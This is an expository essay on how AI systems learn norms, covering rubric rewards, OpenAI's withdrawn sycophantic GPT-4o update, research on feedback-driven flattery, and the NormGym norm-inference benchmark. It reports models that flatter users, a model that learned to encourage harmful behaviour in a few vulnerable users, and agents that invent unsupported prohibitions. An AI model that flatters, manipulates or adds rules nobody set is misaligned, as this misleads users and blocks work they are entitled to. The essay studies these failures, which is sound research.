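The imbalance resembles the difficulty people have in listing prohibitions. An author can name what a good answer should contain, but can't list every way it could be misleading or long-winded. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing the criteria about mistakes left their result unchanged at 37.2%, and suggest that their rubric-writing model had failed to predict the mistakes that mattered. A nurse writing a checklist for the ward robot would probably include knocking, greeting the patient and confirming the medication, but the robot could do all three and still recite the patient's diagnosis from the doorway, where others could hear it.

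A better way of adding up the criteria may help with some of this. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a method from educational testing, where a correct answer to a hard question is better evidence of ability than one to a question that everyone gets right. In the standard form of that model, an answer of quality $\theta$ meets a criterion with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}},$$

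where $b$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a$ is how sharply it separates good answers from bad ones. The method estimates $\theta$ from the whole pattern of criteria met, and uses it as the reward. Compared with adding up points, this raised the average score by 1.7 points across four datasets, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and scientific criteria.

The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet each criterion. This assumption can fail when norms conflict. If a patient asks a question, for example, the better response breaks the rule about being quiet. A rubric author who foresees the conflict can write an exception, but the method can't derive one from a list in which every rule counts as a sign of quality.

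### Whether words are enough

One argument for teaching norms only in words is that a capable model has already read about most common norms, often with the reasons for them, in etiquette guides, staff handbooks, novels and complaints about rude neighbours. It doesn't need ten thousand comparisons to learn that people knock before they enter a bedroom. Someone only has to tell it which norm matters. Constitutional AI, for example, replaced human labels of harm with 16 short principles. People can also use words to forbid something that has never happened, which they can't do with demonstrations, and to state rules that can't be expressed as a sum of feature values.

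If a model generates training examples from a written text, people are still teaching through one channel, the text, even though developers also train on examples and rewards. Those examples and rewards are the means of getting the text into the model. Each step of that process can introduce errors. A developer who writes "be concise" may end up rewarding length because the judge favours longer answers, and will notice only by checking the model's behaviour, so developers need to evaluate the model as well as instruct it.

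Vague terms are harder to deal with. Everyone on the ward may agree that the robot should be respectful, but one patient may find first names friendly and another insulting. A longer definition can cover these two patients, but it will contain further terms that someone has to interpret. Examples can settle a borderline case without a definition, as court rulings do when they apply a statute.

The rubric experiment offers some direct evidence that teaching in words benefits from a second channel. Model-written rubrics worked better when the model writing them had seen a reference answer (35.9% against 32.0%), so the answer supplied something that the model's general knowledge had left out. Examples were most useful when a model turned them into written criteria. Imitating expert answers directly gave the worst result in the table, although that run also used a different training method, which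 may account for part of the gap. Gunjal and colleagues also tried using the same general criteria for every question, which did worse because those criteria missed what particular questions required.

General knowledge is least reliable for local norms that nobody has written down. For example, hospital policy may say to close every door, while the night staff on one ward leave Ms. Jones's door ajar because she panics when it is shut. A robot trained on every hospital handbook would close it. The nurses could explain the exception in one sentence, but they may have followed it for so long that they don't think to mention it until they find the door shut.

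## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also overlook a problem until people use the model. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them when the situation called for a correction or a warning. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

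OpenAI watched early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. To limit the harm, it changed the system prompt that night, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What changed in training

OpenAI fine-tunes its models on example answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written specification, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

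OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, explained that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May was more cautious about the cause. It stated as fact that the model became more sycophantic, that the update added the thumbs signal and that no test before release tracked sycophancy. Its early assessment was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, may together have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed that they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

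Neither account gives the weights of the signals or describes a version trained without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from that signal.

### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

The simplest way to combine reward signals is a weighted average. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT about a business plan that would lose money, and the two signals give these invented scores:

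| Answer | Main signal | Users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If users' ratings carry a share $w$ of the weight, the frank answer scores

$$0.7(1-w)+0.4w=0.7-0.3w,$$

and the flattering one scores $0.5+0.4w$. The flattering answer wins once $w$ exceeds $2/7$, or about 29%. The main signal still favours the frank answer by 0.2, exactly as before, but it no longer decides the outcome.

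Changes that are harmless separately can also do damage together. With ratings at 25% of the total weight, the frank answer beats the flattering one by 0.625 to 0.6. Suppose the developers also add a signal for layout, which scores both answers 0.6, and take its 20% share from the main signal. The frank answer would still win if layout were the only addition, but with the ratings as well, the flattering answer wins by 0.62 to 0.605. If OpenAI's assessment is right, something similar happened in April.

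These two signals measure different things, unlike the reward models averaged in the earlier simulations, so they would sometimes conflict even if they measured users' approval and the quality of advice perfectly.

Training then magnifies the difference in scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the last stage of RLHF, where the model learns to earn high scores. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over a frank one by $e^{kd}$, where $d$ is the flattering answer's reward minus the frank answer's and $k$ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose the model initially flatters 20% of the time and $k=10$. With ratings at 20% of the weight, the flattering answer scores 0.06 lower than the frank one, and its share falls to 12%. With ratings at 50%, it scores 0.15 higher and its share rises to 53%, or to 83% if $k$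 doubles.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty when the model agrees with a user's false belief, just large enough to stop such agreement from increasing. In the last case, the penalty would be 0.15 if the plan's author wrongly believed the plan would make money. The method needs a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build because users often only imply what they believe. The model may also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training.

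Meta has published the kind of comparison that OpenAI's accounts lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to users' approval. Users of Meta AI can put a heart on an answer, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts and gave it a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the method differed slightly from the weighted average described above. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

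| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores fell too. The chatbot became more cheerful. It also learned to say goodbye, because users often put a heart on the last message of a conversation. The most strongly weighted version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

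Han and colleagues noticed that the hearts model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users seldom reward being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so they relied on the safety reward to counteract the fault. They did not measure sycophancy, but OpenAI believes that a similar safeguard failed in GPT-4o. A developer who adds a signal therefore has to check which faults the existing signals were preventing, as well as whether the new one is useful.

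### The warning before release

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

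The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn a thumbs-up should do well on the ratings whether or not its advice is good. The testers judged the model against OpenAI's specification and their own experience, so they could notice problems that users' ratings would not reveal.

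The people making the decision knew about the testers' unease, but OpenAI describes no rule for how much it should count against good quantitative results. This problem is separate from how the rewards were weighted. Better weights might have prevented the flattery, but giving the testers more say could have stopped this release even if the training rewarded the same things. It is harder to tell how much weight such unease deserves, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. A rule that blocked every such update might block many good ones.

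OpenAI promised to consider blocking a launch over problems of behaviour and personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, offer some users an optional early trial, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In its April account, it had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The accounts can't show whether OpenAI kept these promises.

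The update provides only limited evidence about adding a second kind of teaching. Thumbs-up ratings and comparisons are both judgements of answers, so if OpenAI's primary signal came largely from comparisons, as in the standard procedure, the update added another signal of the same kind. OpenAI doesn't say what the primary signal was made from. The testers' comments could have explained in words what was wrong, but OpenAI describes considering them when deciding whether to launch, not using them in training.

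Even a larger trial with better measures could miss harm to a minority of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, some users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour, such as drug use, and rewarded the model for giving it. When only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from cues in the conversation and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests often changed little. Language models played the users, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, so the study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

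### Whether people reward flattery

Well before the update, researchers suspected that human feedback encouraged sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants trained partly on human feedback. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

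To see whether people's judgements could be responsible, Sharma and colleagues had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then worked out which features predicted the answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

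This analysis did not distinguish agreeing with a user who was right from agreeing with one who was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user's claim deserved support from cases where it didn't. The researchers had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user, then compared preferred answers with rejected ones. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

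| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often where it was appropriate. This weakens the claim that human feedback in general teaches models to flatter. But the Arena voters favoured agreement much more strongly when a user's moral claim was invalid, and of the three situations, theirs is the most like that of ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs-up button.

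Shapira and colleagues offer a possible reason. A person who asks a question and then judges the answer may believe a mistake contained in the question, and so prefer an answer that repeats it. They conjecture that training on such judgements produces more sycophancy than training on judgements from independent raters. ChatGPT users who press the thumbs-up button are not independent in this sense, because they are rating answers to their own questions. The Arena result fits the conjecture but doesn't test it, because the datasets also differ in their questions and instructions.

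Even a small average preference for agreement in a reward model can increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user for each question. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several answers per question and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions as the number of answers grew and fell on the others, so an average over all questions would hide much of the increase.

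### What raters fail to notice

Independent raters might reduce the bias towards agreement, but they can still miss the difference between a good answer and a pleasant one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by letting attention vary from one comparison to the next. The probability that a rater prefers the first answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\eta+\beta\Delta)}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the first answer's true lead, $\beta$ is how much attention this comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a pull towards one answer that has nothing to do with its value.

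Suppose the frank answer about the business plan is 2 points better than the flattering one. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0$, raters choose the frank answer 88% of the time. If they skim and $\beta$ falls to 0.1, they choose it 55% of the time, the same rate as careful raters would if it were only 0.2 points better. If the flattering answer's warm tone also lowers $\eta$ to −0.5, they choose the frank answer only 43% of the time. Collecting more votes would make the 43% estimate more precise, but it would not reveal that the raters had missed the problem with the plan.

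Raters' uneven attention to faults can reverse a ranking even when most raters choose the better answer in every pair. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time because C's fault is obvious. If each pair comes up equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins only 60%, so the standard fitting procedure ranks B first.

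Xing suggests recording how long people take to choose, since a quick choice can mean something different from a slow one. In an earlier experiment, 25 people judging the angles of bars took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The choices alone showed almost nothing about the size of the difference. Rating chatbot answers is a different task, so response times may be less informative there.

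People can give reasons for a choice they didn't make, so asking raters for their reasons is an imperfect check. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of each person's choices, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. Participants reported the swap in only 18 of the 200 cases (9%). Psychologists call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness."

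Only 21% of the justifications drew on the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, so some memory of the choice often survived, and 35.5% were too vague to trace to either. The swap came after the choice, so a real system would already have stored the correct label. The study gives a reason to distrust explanations that people write afterwards, but it doesn't show that their original choices were wrong.

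Wu also tested the effect of wrong labels by reversing some of the choices used to train two small reward models. Reversing 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But reversing 16% halved the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers, as did reversing 33% for the larger model. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss this damage.

Replacing human judges with models creates other problems. When Wu told thirteen model judges that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the median judge changed its verdict 91% of the time.

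### Sycophancy beyond the thumbs-up

Developers still use users' approval as a signal. Han and colleagues recommend adjusting its weight and using predicted hearts to screen new models, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. They also suggest rewarding hearts only for answers that score well on helpfulness. In the business-plan example, a minimum of 0.6 on the main signal would exclude the flattering answer no matter how much users liked it.

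Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta recommend using a broader range of raters and better balancing the data between claims that deserve agreement and claims that need correction. They also found a risk in using written criteria as a remedy. They trained a small Llama model with a judge whose criteria emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The resulting model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down.

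Personalisation, which involves no further training, had a larger measured effect. Across 14 models, adding a matching profile of an invented user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Conversations with a different invented user also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. OpenAI's first account of the April update listed more personalisation among the planned improvements.

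## Inferring an unstated norm from conduct and sanctions

On many wards, nobody would have time to teach the robot, so it would have to work out the local norms as a new nurse does, by watching colleagues and noticing when someone objects. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls this normative competence, which it defines as the ability to detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly.

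Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested how well AI agents can infer an unstated norm. They put a newcomer into a simulated community with a hidden norm and gave it 200 steps to discover it. The newcomer could learn from sanctions for its own actions, sanctions for other agents' actions, and the conduct of agents who complied. Sanctions for its own actions are a kind of evaluative feedback. The compliant agents' conduct resembles demonstration, except that they are not trying to teach the newcomer.

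### Why the norms are arbitrary

Language models are trained on a lot of text about ordinary manners, so a test with ordinary norms would partly measure recall of training data. The researchers therefore invented norms that no model could have learned in training, such as a ban on leaving a café through its bottom door.

Real communities have arbitrary norms too. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls a rule "silly" if following it brings no direct material benefit to anyone else, however much it means to the people who follow it. Its example is arrow-making among the Awá people of Brazil. Awá men use only dark feathers and keep their arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips, they carried 402 arrows and used nine. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. A machine that learned only which steps make an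 arrow fly might leave out the dark feathers and break a rule that the community takes seriously.

Silly rules may also help a group maintain its important rules. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, groups with many silly rules that took little effort to follow were less likely to collapse after a false alarm about enforcement, because their members had more chances to see whether others still punished violations. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), agents learned to forage for berries, including one kind whose poison took effect after a long delay. The agents learned to punish violations and obey the taboo on the poisonous berry faster and more reliably when a harmless berry was also taboo.

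Arbitrary norms make the test clean but hard, because prior knowledge can't help a robot infer them. On a real ward, a robot could combine what it sees with what it already knows about hospitals, so it might do better there than its score in an invented community suggests.

### Two hundred steps in a café

The community consists of six to ten agents in a grid-shaped café, each wearing an orange, green or blue shirt. Each agent has an errand with two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving by a door. All except the newcomer follow scripts. Most scripted agents plan routes that follow the norm, but one ignores it, so there are violations to observe. Any agent that breaks the norm gets a red cross that everyone can see for one step.

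The newcomer earns 10 points for each goal. It loses 0.1 for every step, 5 for a collision and 20 for a violation, so a single violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. The 50 norms fall into four families.

| Family | Norms | Example | What the newcomer has to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Nobody may leave through the bottom door | Where an agent goes |
| Procedure | 11 | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns | When or how it moves |
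| Coordination | 16 | The queue goes one step right from the counter, then straight back | Where other agents are standing |
| Allocation | 11 | Orange shirts leave by the left door, green by the bottom and blue by the right | Who is using what |

Six of the access norms show how much the newcomer could learn from each source. Three of them each require everyone to leave by one door (left, bottom or right), and the other three each close one of those doors to everyone. Suppose the newcomer knows that the norm is one of these six. An agent leaves by the bottom door and gets a red cross. Three norms remain possible: the bottom door is closed, everyone must use the left door, or everyone must use the right one. The newcomer can draw this conclusion whoever got the cross, but it loses 20 points if the cross was its own.

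If the agent leaves by the bottom door without a cross, the other three norms remain possible, so this exit is just as informative. A second exit without a cross, through the left door, leaves only the norm that closes the right door. Because sanctions in the café never fail, any move without a cross must be permitted, so the newcomer can identify that norm without seeing a sanction.

Other norms are harder to learn this way. If everyone must use the right door, no number of obedient exits through it can rule out a norm that closes only the left door or only the bottom one. A red cross at each of those doors would rule out both alternatives.

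At every step, the newcomer writes down its best guess about the norm and how confident it is. After 200 steps, its last guess becomes final, and the researchers test the newcomer on three new errands in the café and three in an unfamiliar place, such as a bank or a library. They set up each errand so that the shortest route breaks the norm, which prevents an agent from complying by luck. An agent could still comply by never moving, so the main measure is joint success, which means completing both goals without violating the norm.

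### How well the agents did

The table gives joint success in the familiar café, in per cent.

| Agent | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 |
| Reward-trained network, simpler design | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.0 |
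| Reward-trained network, image-processing design | 44.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 |
| Best human for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of the errand goals. Its joint success fell only to 51.3% in unfamiliar places, so most of what it had learned carried over. Four smaller open-weight models scored 3.3% or less in the café.

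Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm raised its joint success from 44.0% to 90.7%. It could follow most of the norms once it knew them, so its main difficulty was discovering them. Like the written norms that developers use in training, a short statement conveyed what the model had often failed to infer from 200 steps of evidence.

The reward-trained networks used ordinary reinforcement learning, with a separate network for each norm. Each network practised for a million steps, 5,000 times as many as the language models had. The networks could see the red crosses on other agents, but they learned only from their own rewards. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, the two designs completed 100.0% and 98.3% of their goals. With the penalties, they completed only 10.7% and 16.0%, spent more than half their steps waiting, and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of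 the test errands.

A network that can't identify which rule led to a 20-point loss can avoid further losses by standing still. The networks' input also left out some of the history that a norm can depend on, such as whether an agent has already visited a particular zone. The result therefore shows the limits of one standard method, and other ways of learning from reward might do better.

The human score reflects only the best performance on each norm, so the average participant could have done worse than Claude Opus 5. Fifty people each tried two of 25 norms, so about four people tried each norm. If each person independently had a 41% chance of mastering a norm, at least one of the four would master it 88% of the time. The researchers included people only to check that the task was solvable, which it was, although even the best participants scored only 67% on the allocation norms.

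### Which evidence the models used

Li and colleagues tracked what the models learned by having GPT-5.6 Sol score each written guess from 1 to 7 for how closely it matched the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly in the first 50 steps and then changed little, even though the models kept breaking the norm and being sanctioned.

A model's guesses improved most after its own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant conduct. The models therefore relied most on the evidence that is most burdensome to collect. The human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations.

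In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without being sanctioned. Any one of these moves was enough to refute the inference, but the model kept it until step 96, when it was sanctioned for a move of its own.

The averages probably overstate this weakness. When a model acts on its guess about the norm and is sanctioned, the guess is usually wrong or incomplete. A sanction against another agent may only confirm a guess that is already right, and most compliant moves will also be consistent with that guess. Even an ideal learner might therefore revise its guesses most after its own violations.

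The test also made a model's own sanctions easier to notice and remember than other agents' sanctions. According to the published prompts, the model gets a text message when it is sanctioned, and its memory keeps the last ten steps plus up to five of its older sanctions. Another agent's sanction appears only as a red cross in the current picture, and the standard record of past steps doesn't include it. A fairer comparison would give the model the same kind of record for every agent's sanctions.

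Neither explanation accounts for the 173 moves. These moves contradicted the model's belief, and there were about three per step, so the model didn't need a long memory to notice them. The model had all three sources of evidence but used only one to correct its mistake. Adding a channel doesn't help if the learner can't use the information in it.

### Norms, habits and invented rules

Even a model that found the norm often added rules of its own. Under one queueing norm, Claude Opus 5 correctly described where to join and when to move forward, but also invented an exit route and several areas to avoid. Across all its final guesses, 43% of the rules it stated were unsupported additions, and another 29% repeated the task instructions. Invented rules hardly lower joint success, because an agent that avoids a permitted area can still complete its errand. A ward robot that invented prohibitions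 might take long detours or refuse to enter a room where a patient needs it.

Some invented rules could come from habits that several agents happen to share. To test this, Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had followed perfectly and gave all the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, such as pausing after every move. The model still scored 100% on six norms. It did worse on two that involved closing a door, and for one of them it inferred a rule about giving way from the pauses. This suggests that the model was usually doing more than copying, but the researchers tested only norms that it had already followed perfectly.

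*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) found much more copying in a conversational test. A small language model joined two others in discussing exam questions. The others shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's answer followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble", and otherwise replied "No response." A memory of earlier discussions did little to help the newcomer find the norm. A separate component that studied the discussions and edited the newcomer's answers to fit helped more. But when the other models also had personal quirks that nobody enforced, the component generally copied those too.

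Wynn and colleagues then limited the newcomer's answers to 200 words and gave the others long-winded quirks, such as writing a sonnet before answering, so that copying a quirk would leave less room for the answer. A newcomer that could distinguish the norm from the quirks would have left out the sonnet. But the newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell steeply in nearly all the versions tested, and by more than half when the strongest model did the editing. Preschool children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying has a drawback, according to earlier research that the paper cites.

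The two tests differ in their models and tasks, and in what the newcomer can see. In the café, a cross marks the agent that broke the norm, so the newcomer can compare that agent's move with those of unmarked agents. In the discussions, the established members always comply, so only the newcomer receives sanctions, and a refusal doesn't show which part of its answer was wrong. *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tests the same ability in group chats, where scripted characters follow a hidden norm and react when the model breaks it.

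### Learning norms from conduct without sanctions

*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes agents that learn norms from others' conduct, the evidence that the language models neglected. Their simulated world has no sanctions. Agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when a nearby river gets dirty. Three experienced agents follow five norms, including one that forbids taking apples from someone else's territory and one that requires cleaners to clean the river once it is more than 30% dirty. A newcomer watches them for 300 steps while collecting apples itself.

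The newcomer starts with a list of 68 possible norms and gives each a low probability. It assumes that the others pursue their own interests except where a shared norm stops them. When an agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$, the newcomer updates the probability of each norm $\nu$ by Bayes' rule,

$$P(\nu\mid s,a)\propto \pi(a\mid s,\nu)\,P(\nu),$$

where $\pi(a\mid s,\nu)$ is how likely the action would be if the norm were in force. To calculate it, the newcomer plans from the other agent's point of view and assumes, as in reward-rational choice, that better actions are more likely.

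Suppose a newcomer watches an agent pass an apple in its neighbour's territory. Taking the apple is worth 2 points more to the agent than walking on if no norm forbids it, and 2 points less if one does. The agent would then walk on 12% of the time without the norm and 88% of the time with it, so each time the newcomer sees it walk on, the odds that the norm exists rise by a factor of 7.4. A newcomer who initially gives the norm a 5% chance of existing would put it above 95% after three such observations. Seeing an agent take the apple lowers the odds by the same factor, so 173 such observations would leave a mistaken belief in the norm with practically no probability.

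This approach can reveal a prohibition that everyone obeys if the observer knows what people would otherwise want to do. It works for apples because the agents always want them, but it wouldn't reveal the rule against reading charts aloud because nobody on the ward particularly wants to do that.

The newcomers learned most of the five norms within the 300 steps, while earlier methods that learned from sanctions by trial and error needed millions. On average they found 83% of the norms in force, but only 32% of the norms they adopted were real. Some of the false ones overlapped with real ones, because the method judged each norm separately. Others concerned situations that never arose. The river never got more than 55% dirty, so nobody moved when it was dirtier than that, and some newcomers concluded that moving then was forbidden.

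Newcomers also had trouble learning a real norm that required farmers to pay their cleaners in apples. A farmer had to chase a cleaner to pay it and often failed. Newcomers took these failures as evidence against the norm, and after 300 steps they gave it an average probability of only 0.4. Sanctions could have helped. If others had scolded a farmer for not paying, a newcomer could have inferred that the obligation existed but was hard to fulfil. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that sanctions provide evidence of a norm as well as a motive to follow it.

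The agents had several advantages over the language models. They started with a complete list of candidate norms, which included the right ones, and a good model of their world and of what the others wanted. The language models had to put the norm into words without a list. The two scores therefore can't be compared directly, but the experiment shows that a learner can get a great deal from conduct if its designers build in a way to interpret it. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar approach to other agents' sanctions, in which a dedicated component learns from every public sanction which behaviour the group approves of.

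### Training a small model

Li and colleagues tried to teach these skills by fine-tuning Qwen3-VL-4B, a small language model that had no joint success before training. They trained on 33 of the norms and kept 17 for testing. One version learned to pick the true norm from a list after seeing an episode's history. Another learned to choose a compliant action, and a third learned to judge whether another agent's move broke the norm. A fourth learned both acting and judging.

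| Training task | Accuracy on the task, before and after | Joint success in the café |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the norm | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Acting | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Acting and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

All four versions got much better at what they had practised, but little of this carried over to the café. The combination did best, even though it saw only half as many examples of each task as the versions trained on a single task. However, the test had only three errands for each of 17 norms, so 13.7% is seven successes out of 51 and 3.9% is two. The researchers report only one training run per condition. The comparison also puts judging at a disadvantage, because only the other versions began with extra training on successful café episodes.

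After training, the model still hardly changed its guesses about the norm when it saw other agents break or follow it. One likely reason is that most of the training didn't reward better guesses. In the acting task, a correct action earned a full point, and any non-blank written guess earned a tenth of a point, right or wrong. Rewarding the model for revising a guess after seeing conduct that contradicted it would test more directly whether it can learn to do so. Larger models might also respond differently.

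### From the café to a ward

The inference is easier in the café than in most real communities because the norm stays the same, every violation draws an immediate and public sanction, and the scripted agents behave predictably. A nurse may instead wait until the end of her shift to complain, or say nothing at all. If colleagues object to only half of all violations, each exit without an objection only doubles the odds that the door is open to everyone, instead of proving it. A robot that started at even odds would need five such exits to be about 97% sure. Norms can also change, and a robot that stopped revising its beliefs after 50 steps would miss any later change.

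The results are also specific to the models tested. Newer models were already available by autumn 2026, and they may make better use of what other agents do.

In other respects, a ward would be easier, because human colleagues mix teaching methods when they can and might tell the robot about the door after its second mistake. The scripted agents in the café never explain anything, and the newcomer can't ask them to, because it can only move in one of four directions or wait.
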